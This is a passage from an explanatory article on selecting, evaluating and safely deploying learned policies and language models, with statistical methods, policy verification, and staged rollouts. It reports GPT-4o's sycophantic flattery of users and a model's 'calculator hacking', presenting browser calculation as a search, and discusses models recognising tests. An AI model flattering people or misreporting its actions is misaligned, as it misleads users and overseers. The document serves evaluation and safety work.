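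A gradient-based search repeatedly adjusts an input to bring the network closer to the forbidden output. It is faster than a verifier, but it found only 1,421 of the 2,126 collision violations, missing a third of them, and it can never prove that a policy is safe.

The violations found in 778 policies show that bad inputs exist, but not that a robot would meet them often, since the study allowed any combination of laser readings within the chosen limits. The other two policies could still be unsafe, because the six checks they passed didn't cover moving obstacles or collisions that develop over several steps.

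Checking a single decision usually took seconds, but the checks for turning in a full circle covered 12 decisions in a row and usually took hours. Almost 10% of all checks, all of them in this group, hit the 12-hour limit. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) reports that tools for checking single decisions are the most mature, while long episodes, networks with memory, and transformers (the type of network behind language models) remain open problems. A policy can also pass every single-decision check and still fail because small errors build up.

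Newer tools can map the region of inputs that leads to bad decisions, which gives some idea of how serious a violation is. In one aircraft-collision test in the survey, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map this region, while an approximate one covered 90.5% of it in 0.3 seconds. A team could rank its candidates by the size of these regions, provided it also considers how often the inputs in them occur.

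### Keeping policies that agree

A team can't always say in advance which outputs are wrong. For such cases, *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning* (Amir, Maayan and colleagues, 2023) suggests choosing policies that agree with one another on unfamiliar inputs. The method assumes that good decisions tend to be alike, while bad ones can be wrong in many different ways.

They trained policies with different seeds and kept 16 that did well in the training conditions. For every pair, a verifier found the largest difference between their outputs over a wider range of inputs. The researchers gave each policy a disagreement score, which is the average of its largest differences from the others, and removed the quarter with the highest scores. They repeated this until the remaining scores were nearly equal. A longer version of the study, by Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying the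 Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, gives these results:

| Task | Network inputs | Policies of 16 that did well in new conditions | Policies kept | Kept policies that did well | Chance of this with a random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a longer track | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2% |
| Driving out of a valley to a more distant flag | 2 | 12 | 5 | 5 | 18% |
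| Controlling heavier internet traffic | 30 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 6% |

The last column gives the probability that a random selection of the same size would contain only good policies. The result on any one task is not conclusive, but success on all three is unlikely to be luck. The method also needs no trials in the new conditions.

Comparing policies with a verifier takes a lot of computing. The internet task needed 24,000 verifier checks for 120 pairs of policies, and 12 of those checks hadn't finished after 12 hours. Comparing the policies on 1,000 random inputs instead takes far less computing. This also left only good policies on the pole-balancing task, but it sometimes kept bad ones on the other two tasks.

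Agreement doesn't guarantee that a policy is right. In CoinRun, policies that all learned to run right instead of looking for the coin would agree with each other. Amir and colleagues also acknowledge that their method assumes there is only one good solution. A policy with an unusual but excellent strategy would disagree with the rest, and the method would eliminate it early.

### Forecasting failures in a larger deployment

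Language models are much too large for these verifiers and answer so many requests that very rare failures will happen. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a test of only hundreds of requests to estimate how bad the worst of many thousands will be. A model's answers to the same request vary, so even a request it nearly always refuses has some probability *p* of producing a harmful answer. They measure *p* for every request in the test and extrapolate from the highest values.

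The method converts each probability *p* to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*). For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of requests scoring above ψ falls in a nearly straight line when ψ is high. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the number of requests expected in use. Because the line is straight, each tenfold increase in requests multiplies the predicted −ln *p* of the worst request by the same factor.

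For example, suppose the worst request in 100 has a probability of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. The exponent rises from −6 to −4, so the factor is two thirds. The forecast for 10,000 requests is 10^−2.67, or about 0.2%, and for 100,000 it is 10^−1.78, or about 1.7%.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting 90,000 requests from 900. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low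 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

The forecasts assume that real requests will resemble those in the test, but people who want a harmful answer will change their approach if it fails. The line also depends on only ten points, and the tests extended it by at most three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues think it could be extended to billions of requests, but checking that would have cost too much.

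They also used the forecasts to decide which of two language models would write the more effective harmful requests on a fixed budget. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that was more often the right choice. When the true results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. They are therefore better for spotting a large difference in risk than for separating two similar candidates.

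### Veto, constraint or cost

A team has to decide how its search for failures will affect the choice, preferably before it sees the results. The simplest rule is to veto any candidate with a confirmed failure that nobody would accept. This is reasonable if the failure could happen in use and testers can reproduce it on the real system. But a thorough search can find some failure in almost every candidate, as the robot study did, so a strict veto might leave nothing to deploy. Jones and colleagues also warn that a search can turn up failures too rare to occur in practice.

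A constraint works better for failures that a team can tolerate if they are rare enough. The team might require 95% confidence that a policy fails less than once in 10,000 episodes, and then choose the policy with the highest average return among those that qualify. A candidate that completes 3,000 random episodes without failing may be safe, but it doesn't yet qualify, so the finalists need more trials or guided tests. The rule of three doesn't apply to guided tests that find no failures, because they can miss failures when the predictor guiding them is poor.

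If the harm has a price, the team can subtract it from the average return:

adjusted value = average return − (cost of a failure × failure rate)

Suppose policy A averages 90 points before any deduction for crashes and crashes once in 1,000 races, while policy B averages 89 and crashes once in 20,000. B is better if the deduction per crash is more than about 1,050 points. If the estimate of A's crash rate could be wrong by a factor of three either way, that threshold could be anywhere from about 340 to 3,500 points. A team that deducts 10,000 points per crash can safely choose B, but one that deducts 1,000 needs a better estimate of A's crash rate.

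With any of these rules, the team should search equally hard for failures in every finalist. If it searches only the leader and finds a failure, it may replace the leader with a runner-up that would have failed just as often. Testing the runner-up on the situations that defeated the leader is also unfair, because the search selected them for the leader's weaknesses. The team should search the runner-up separately, and should still expect some failures to appear only in a staged release to real users.

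## Estimating the winner's performance and deciding whether to deploy it

Once a team has picked a policy, it still has to predict how well that policy will do in use and decide whether it should replace the incumbent. The winning score overestimates that performance on average, so the team needs a better estimate. The several ways to get one can give quite different answers from the same data.

Suppose ten finalists were each tested in 400 trials. The winner succeeded in 340 of them (85%) and the runner-up in 336 (84%). The true success rates of policies like these average 80%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The standard errors below assume a success rate of 80%, so the standard error for 400 trials is 2 points.

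| Method | Estimate | 95% interval | Extra trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected score | 85.0% | 81.1% to 88.9% | 0 |
| Fresh test | 82.5% | 80.0% to 85.0% | 1,000 |
| Half the trials to choose, half to score | 83.0% | 77.5% to 88.5% | 0 |
| Shrinkage | 82.5% | 79.7% to 85.3% | 0 |
| Simultaneous interval for all ten | 85.0% | 79.4% to 90.6% | 0 |
| Conditional on having won | 82.9% | 70.0% to 88.6% | 0 |
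| Hybrid of the last two | 82.9% | 78.1% to 88.7% | 0 |

### Fresh tests and split data

The team then runs the winner, unchanged, in new trials drawn from the deployment distribution. In the example, it succeeds in 825 of 1,000. Because the new trials played no part in choosing the winner, they give an unbiased estimate of its success rate, and the interval is narrow because all the trials go to one policy. Including the 400 old trials would overstate the success rate by about 0.6 percentage points on average.

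If the winner fails its fresh test, the team may give the runner-up its own test, then the third-placed policy, and release the first one that passes. Each additional test gives an inadequate policy another chance to pass by luck, so this procedure is more likely to release one than a single test would be.

Splitting the existing data requires no new trials. The team chooses a policy using the first 200 trials of each candidate, then estimates the chosen policy's success rate from its other 200. In the example, the same policy leads after 200 trials and succeeds in 166 of the other 200, or 83%. But choosing on half the data lowers the chosen policy's expected true success rate, here from 82.2% to 81.8%. The loss can be much larger. In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023) ran simulations based on JOBSTART, an American trial of job training at 13 sites, and found that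 choosing the best site on half the data reduced the true benefit at the chosen site by more than a quarter.

Splitting also uses 1,800 scoring trials on the nine policies that were not selected. A team that can still run trials should therefore test the winner in new ones, and use splitting only for data that already exist.

### Corrections that need no new trials

Shrinkage moves the score toward the average of all the candidates, by half the distance in this example. Its interval is almost as narrow as the fresh test's, but it is reliable only if the team is right about how the true rates are spread. Andrews and colleagues also simulated choosing the neighborhoods where children from poor families later earn the most. How often shrinkage intervals that assumed a bell curve contained the true value varied by American city, from as low as 1% of the time to over 80%.

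A *simultaneous interval* makes no assumption about the spread. The team widens the intervals for all ten candidates until there is a 95% chance that every one of them is right, so the winner's interval has at least a 95% chance of being right whichever policy wins. For ten independent scores, each interval extends 2.80 standard errors either side of the score instead of 1.96, and for 100 it extends about 3.5. The method fails if the team counts only the finalists when other candidates could have won on the same trials. The interval is also still centered on the winner's inflated score.

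*Conditional inference* uses the fact that the winner had to beat 84% to win. Its score therefore came from a bell curve with everything below 84% cut off. If the true rate is μ, the standard error is *s*, the winner's score is *x* and the runner-up's is *a*, the chance of a score at least this high, given a win, is

[1 − Φ((*x* − μ)/*s*)] / [1 − Φ((*a* − μ)/*s*)]

The estimate is the value of μ that makes this chance 50%. A policy with a true rate of 82.9% would score at least 84% about 28% of the time and at least 85% about 14% of the time. Since 14% is half of 28%, the estimate is 82.9%. The ends of the interval are the values of μ that make the chance 2.5% and 97.5%.

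The lower end of the interval in the example is 70%, even though a policy that succeeds 70% of the time would almost never score 84% in 400 trials. The interval extends that low because such a policy, if it did reach 84%, would probably score only just above it, as the winner did. A close runner-up therefore leaves the lower end almost unconstrained. If the runner-up had scored 80%, the interval would have been 80.7% to 88.9%, nearly the same as the uncorrected one.

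Andrews and colleagues recommend a *hybrid* for most purposes. It starts with a very cautious simultaneous interval, here 78.0% to 92.0%, then does the conditional calculation assuming the true rate lies inside it. In the neighborhood study, the conditional intervals averaged 21.5 percentile points wide and the hybrid ones 3.6. But the conditional method gives a stronger guarantee, because it holds for each possible winner separately, while the hybrid's holds on average over the policies that might have won. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, the hybrid's intervals were wider than necessary, which could lead a company to reject a good policy.

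### Dividing 5,000 trials

The fresh test in the example brought the total to 5,000 trials. The team could have divided them differently between choosing among the ten finalists and testing the winner. The table assumes that it tests the finalists equally:

| Trials for choosing | Trials for the fresh test | Expected true rate of the pick | Fresh test's 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 82.3% | no fresh test |
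| 4,500 | 500 | 82.2% | ±3.5 |
| 4,000 | 1,000 | 82.2% | ±2.5 |
| 3,000 | 2,000 | 82.0% | ±1.8 |
| 2,500 | 2,500 | 81.9% | ±1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 81.4% | ±1.2 |

Reserving the first 1,000 trials lowers the expected true rate by only about 0.1 points, or about 0.2 with 100 candidates instead of ten. An unbiased estimate is worth that small loss, and a team could make up for it by dropping weak finalists early instead of testing all ten equally.

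The right size for the fresh test depends on the gain the team hopes to confirm. Suppose the team knows the incumbent's success rate precisely and wants to be 95% confident that the new policy is better. For an 80% chance of confirming a true gain, it needs about 620 fresh trials if the gain is 4 points, 2,500 if it is 2 points, and 9,900 if it is 1 point. A team that has no incumbent and must release one of the ten can manage with a small fresh test, because the result won't change its decision.

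### Three rules that disagree

The simplest decision rule is to deploy the policy with the highest estimate. A more cautious one takes the policy with the highest lower confidence bound, and so favors policies with many trials. A third keeps the incumbent unless the lower bound on the *improvement* over it is above zero. Here is a case in which each rule picks a different policy, with 95% one-sided bounds:

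| Policy | Successes | Score | Lower bound | Lower bound on the gain over the incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44 of 50 | 88% | 80.4% | −2.2 points |
| B | 504 of 600 | 84% | 81.5% | −2.0 points |
| Incumbent | 328 of 400 | 82% | 78.8% | |

A has the highest estimate and B has the highest lower bound, but the third rule keeps the incumbent because neither policy's gain over it is clearly above zero. The incumbent has the lowest estimate and the lowest lower bound of the three, and it stays only because the rule requires a new policy to show a clear improvement before replacing it.

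If the team had no incumbent, it would have no reason to use the third rule and should compare shrunken estimates, which account for A's short test. The third rule makes sense when customers rely on an incumbent. Based on the table, an easy next step would be to test the incumbent again from the same starting states as B. The incumbent's 400 trials contribute more to the uncertainty about B's gain than B's 600 do, so retesting it might be enough to decide whether to deploy B.

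### How the improvement rule developed

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) turned the third rule into an algorithm for logged data. The user sets a minimum performance, such as the incumbent's, and the largest acceptable chance of returning a policy that falls below it. The algorithm uses a fifth of the logged episodes to find one promising candidate and the other four fifths to calculate a lower bound on that candidate's performance. It returns the candidate if the bound reaches the minimum, and "No Solution Found" otherwise.

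The procedure tests only one candidate because testing two bad ones could double the chance of accepting a bad policy. It uses one fifth of the data to choose the candidate and four fifths to test it, which is nearly the reverse of the best split in the example with 5,000 trials. The test needs most of the data because reweighted episodes are so noisy.

Thomas and colleagues offered three ways to calculate the bound. The safest makes no assumption about the shape of the data. Its permitted error rate was 5%, but it was never wrong in 100,000 trials on simulated data with a few very large values. A bound this conservative rejects many good policies. A bootstrap, which estimates the uncertainty by resampling the data, had an error rate close to 5% but does not strictly guarantee that the rate stays within the permitted limit.

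The paper also described repeating the procedure to improve a policy in steps, but it understated how error accumulates over many rounds. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected the limit on the chance of ever accepting a bad policy from twice the error rate of one test to *k* times that rate after *k* rounds. With a 5% error rate per test, the limit reaches 100% after 20 rounds and no longer guarantees anything. A team that plans 20 updates and wants an overall limit of 5% has to run each test at a 0.25% error rate.

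Later work changed how many candidates are tested at once and what they must beat. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) tests several candidates and limits the expected share of bad policies among those that pass, a weaker guarantee than limiting the chance that any bad policy passes. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) lets a driving policy replace the current one if the lower bound on its performance exceeds the current policy's estimated performance. This rule treats that estimate as exact. In the example above, B would have passed if the current policy had scored 81% instead of 82%, even though the lower bound on B's gain would still have been about −1 point.

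The 2015 algorithm already searched for a candidate that it predicted would pass the test. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) works out the trade-off between the size of an improvement and the chance of confirming it. Its method looks for policies with both a large expected gain and a high expected *z*-score, the gain divided by its standard error. Suppose policy P has an expected gain of 6 points with a standard error of 4, and policy Q has an expected gain of 3 points with a standard error of 1.2. If passing requires a *z*-score of at least 1.645, P will pass about 44% of the time and Q about 80%.

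The method covers single decisions, such as which treatment to give each patient, and scores policies by reweighting logged outcomes. The policy with the highest expected *z*-score stays close to the old one and makes a small improvement that can be estimated with confidence. Any policy with a larger expected gain is less likely to pass the test. The calculation can also show, before the team looks at any test outcomes, that there are too few data to confirm any policy.

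### The price of caution

One objection to the improvement rule is that it keeps worse policies in use. With 1,000 fresh trials and a well-measured incumbent, a policy that is truly 1 point better passes only about 20% of the time, so customers usually go on using the worse one.

Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, measured both the harm avoided and the gains missed by deploying cautiously. In *best-of-N sampling*, a language model writes *N* answers and a scoring model picks one. Each value of *N* is in effect a different policy, and the incumbent is *N* = 1, the plain model. A large *N* can lead to worse answers, because a larger set is more likely to include a bad one that the scoring model overrates.

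They compared choosing the *N* with the highest estimated value against choosing the *N* with the highest lower bound on improvement, with a return to *N* = 1 if no bound was positive. The bounds were simultaneous, so they allowed for the search over many values of *N*. These results are for one language model, Qwen3.5-4B, on school mathematics problems, with two scoring models and two ways of estimating from logged data. They show the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, and how often the choice made the model worse:

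| Scoring model | Estimator | Highest estimate | Improvement rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | Importance weighting | −0.84, worse in 77% | 0.00, worse in 1% |
| OASST | Doubly robust | −0.82, worse in 73% | −0.19, worse in 14% |
| Skywork | Importance weighting | +2.57, never worse | +0.38, never worse |
| Skywork | Doubly robust | +2.91, never worse | +2.23, never worse |

With the OASST scorer, no value of *N* beat the incumbent, and the cautious rule prevented most of the harm. With the Skywork scorer, the rule prevented no harm and gave up 2.2 points with the noisier estimator. The more precise estimator reduced that loss to 0.7 points.

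The 14% shows that the rule is only as reliable as its bounds. At *N* = 256, the logged data from 3,973 problems were about as informative as 25 ordinary trials, and the doubly robust 95% intervals contained the true value only 85% of the time.

The rule mostly misses small gains, which is the main reply to the objection. In the test with 1,000 fresh trials, a policy that is 4 points better passes about 94% of the time. A team can also adjust the required confidence. Requiring 95% confidence roughly amounts to treating a harmful switch as 19 times as bad as missing an improvement of the same size. That may be right for a medical policy, but it's excessive for a game opponent that the company can withdraw in an hour.

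A deployer can also replace the incumbent only in part. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) describes a version of the 2015 method that mixes the new policy with the old one in steps of 10% and picks the mixture with the highest lower bound. In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2025) use half of the data to find all the policies that might be best, then construct policies that abstain where those candidates disagree. They use the other half to choose among the resulting policies. The incumbent can then handle the cases where the chosen policy abstains.

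A partial change also takes less evidence. *A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems* (2026) compares finding the best treatment for every type of patient with finding any rule that beats treating everyone alike. For the second task, it is enough to be confident that the treatment helps one type and harms another, even if its effects on the other types remain uncertain.

### Releasing in stages

All of these intervals allow for chance but not for differences between the test and the real world. In the JOBSTART trial, the best site raised earnings by more than $6,500 per person over two years, far more than the other sites did. Andrews and colleagues found that correcting for selection changed the estimate by at most $3. Yet when the US government copied the program at 12 new sites, earnings there were $1,135 lower than without it, though that difference was within the margin of error. The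 winner's curse could not explain the worse results, which probably came from other differences, such as the original site's close links with local employers.

A staged release is a way to find such differences while the damage is still limited. It often starts with *shadow running*, in which the new policy receives real inputs and its choices are recorded but not carried out. This can reveal slow responses, inputs that never appeared in the test, and how often the new policy disagrees with the incumbent. Because the incumbent is still in control, shadow running doesn't show what the new policy's choices would have led to. For example, it doesn't test how a racing policy would handle the results of its own late braking.

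Next, the team gives the new policy to a small, randomly chosen share of users and compares them with users of the incumbent over the same days, so that a holiday or server fault affects both groups. Randomizing by user instead of by episode matters if people adapt to the policy, as players do to an opponent.

Before this stage starts, the team should write down what would make it expand the release, stop it or roll it back. The team will check the results every day, so it needs a sequential test. The rule for stopping can reasonably require less evidence than the rule for expanding, since a needless pause usually does less harm than releasing a harmful policy. *Rollback* means returning everyone to the incumbent, which has to be kept ready to run. It doesn't undo a crash or a bad medical decision, so policies that can cause such harm need stronger evidence before any user is exposed to them.

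Live use can expose several mistakes from earlier steps. If the team gave rain too little weight, real races will still include rain as often as it actually occurs. A policy will lose its advantage if that advantage came from exploiting a simulator's faulty collisions or from suiting a test the team had reused for months. A policy that had raced only AI opponents will face human drivers who lunge at it. But a staged release of the winner can't reveal selection regret, because it never runs the better policy that the team eliminated in the first round.

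A limited rollout may also miss rare failures. Suppose a service runs a million episodes a day and gives the new policy 1% of them. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 episodes has a 63% chance of appearing on the first day and a 95% chance within three days. One that occurs once in a million episodes will probably go unseen for weeks, but happen about once a day after full release.

Some teams release several finalists at once and keep the one that does best, which reintroduces the winner's curse. If five equally good policies each run 10,000 live episodes with a success rate of 80%, the best score will be about half a percentage point too high, and more if episodes from the same user tend to have similar outcomes. That may be as large as the improvement the team hoped for. If none of the five is better than the incumbent and each gets its own test at the 5% level, the chance that at least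 one passes can be as high as 23%. The team should therefore compare the live winner with the incumbent again, using only episodes that took place after the choice.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Real users can also favor the wrong candidate. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its checks.

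The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The offline tests, including those of behavior, generally looked good. In a randomized comparison of ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use, a small number of users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about its tone and style, and no one had explicitly told them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk but had no test for it in its release process.

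The company therefore had to choose between favorable numbers and a few people's misgivings. It released the update because users had responded well, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday the model was clearly misbehaving. That night OpenAI changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model receives, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

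The main problem was probably what the user comparison measured, not the winner's curse. It measured approval, and the update had been trained partly on approval, so the test missed the same faults as the training. A larger comparison would have measured approval more precisely without revealing those faults. In its first account, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. For example, a user may like a flattering answer that serves them badly over the following month.

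The speed of the rollout also mattered. The small comparison was a proper first stage, but the release then reached everyone in about a day, before anyone had monitored a larger group for long.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's judgment and the user comparison looks good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, announce even subtle updates and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model first. Letting testers block a release makes sense when the numbers don't measure what worries them, but it gives a few people's taste a lot of power. A team can limit that power by collecting examples when someone says a model feels off, then counting how often the old and new versions behave that way.

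### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI has since developed a way to see how a model responds to ordinary users' messages before it is released. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take recent conversations with the old model, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and have the candidate model write the next answer. Another model then checks the answers for both known and new kinds of misbehavior.

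This method avoids the main weakness of logged data because the candidate writes its own answer, so nobody has to guess what it would have written. However, it doesn't capture the user's reaction. It simulates one answer at a time, so it could miss harm that builds up over a long conversation, though simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. It compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before. Among misbehaviors whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, and the usual tests did so in 7. The typical forecast was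 off by a factor of 1.5.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the results. They expected to beat a simple guess that each rate would match the previous model's. The simulation was closer than this guess for 11 of the 20 misbehaviors but no better overall, partly because many of the rates hardly changed. It was closer in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which is where a forecast matters most.

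The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated setting and the real one. If the simulation had copied the real setting perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

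Replayed conversations also give the model fewer signs that it is being tested. When asked to sort conversations, GPT-5.2 labeled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests.

People outside OpenAI can't use its private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. With this data, the method correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in about 64% of comparisons. That is better than chance but not accurate enough to choose between similar finalists.

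OpenAI still relies on targeted searches for rare failures because it doesn't expect the method to measure behavior rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Replays can help a team decide whether a candidate is ready for its first users, but the team still needs a staged release to learn how those users respond.

### What to report about a selection

A reader can't judge a winner's score without knowing how the team chose the winner. A short report should state:

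- how many candidates there were, including the checkpoints, seeds and settings that the team discarded along the way
- how many trials each candidate had, and whether the candidates shared starting states
- which conditions the trials covered, how much weight each had, and which known conditions the team left out
- the rule for choosing and for replacing the incumbent, when the team fixed it, and any later changes
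- the result of the fresh test, with its number of trials and its interval, next to the incumbent's result in the same conditions and a count of any earlier fresh tests, including failed ones
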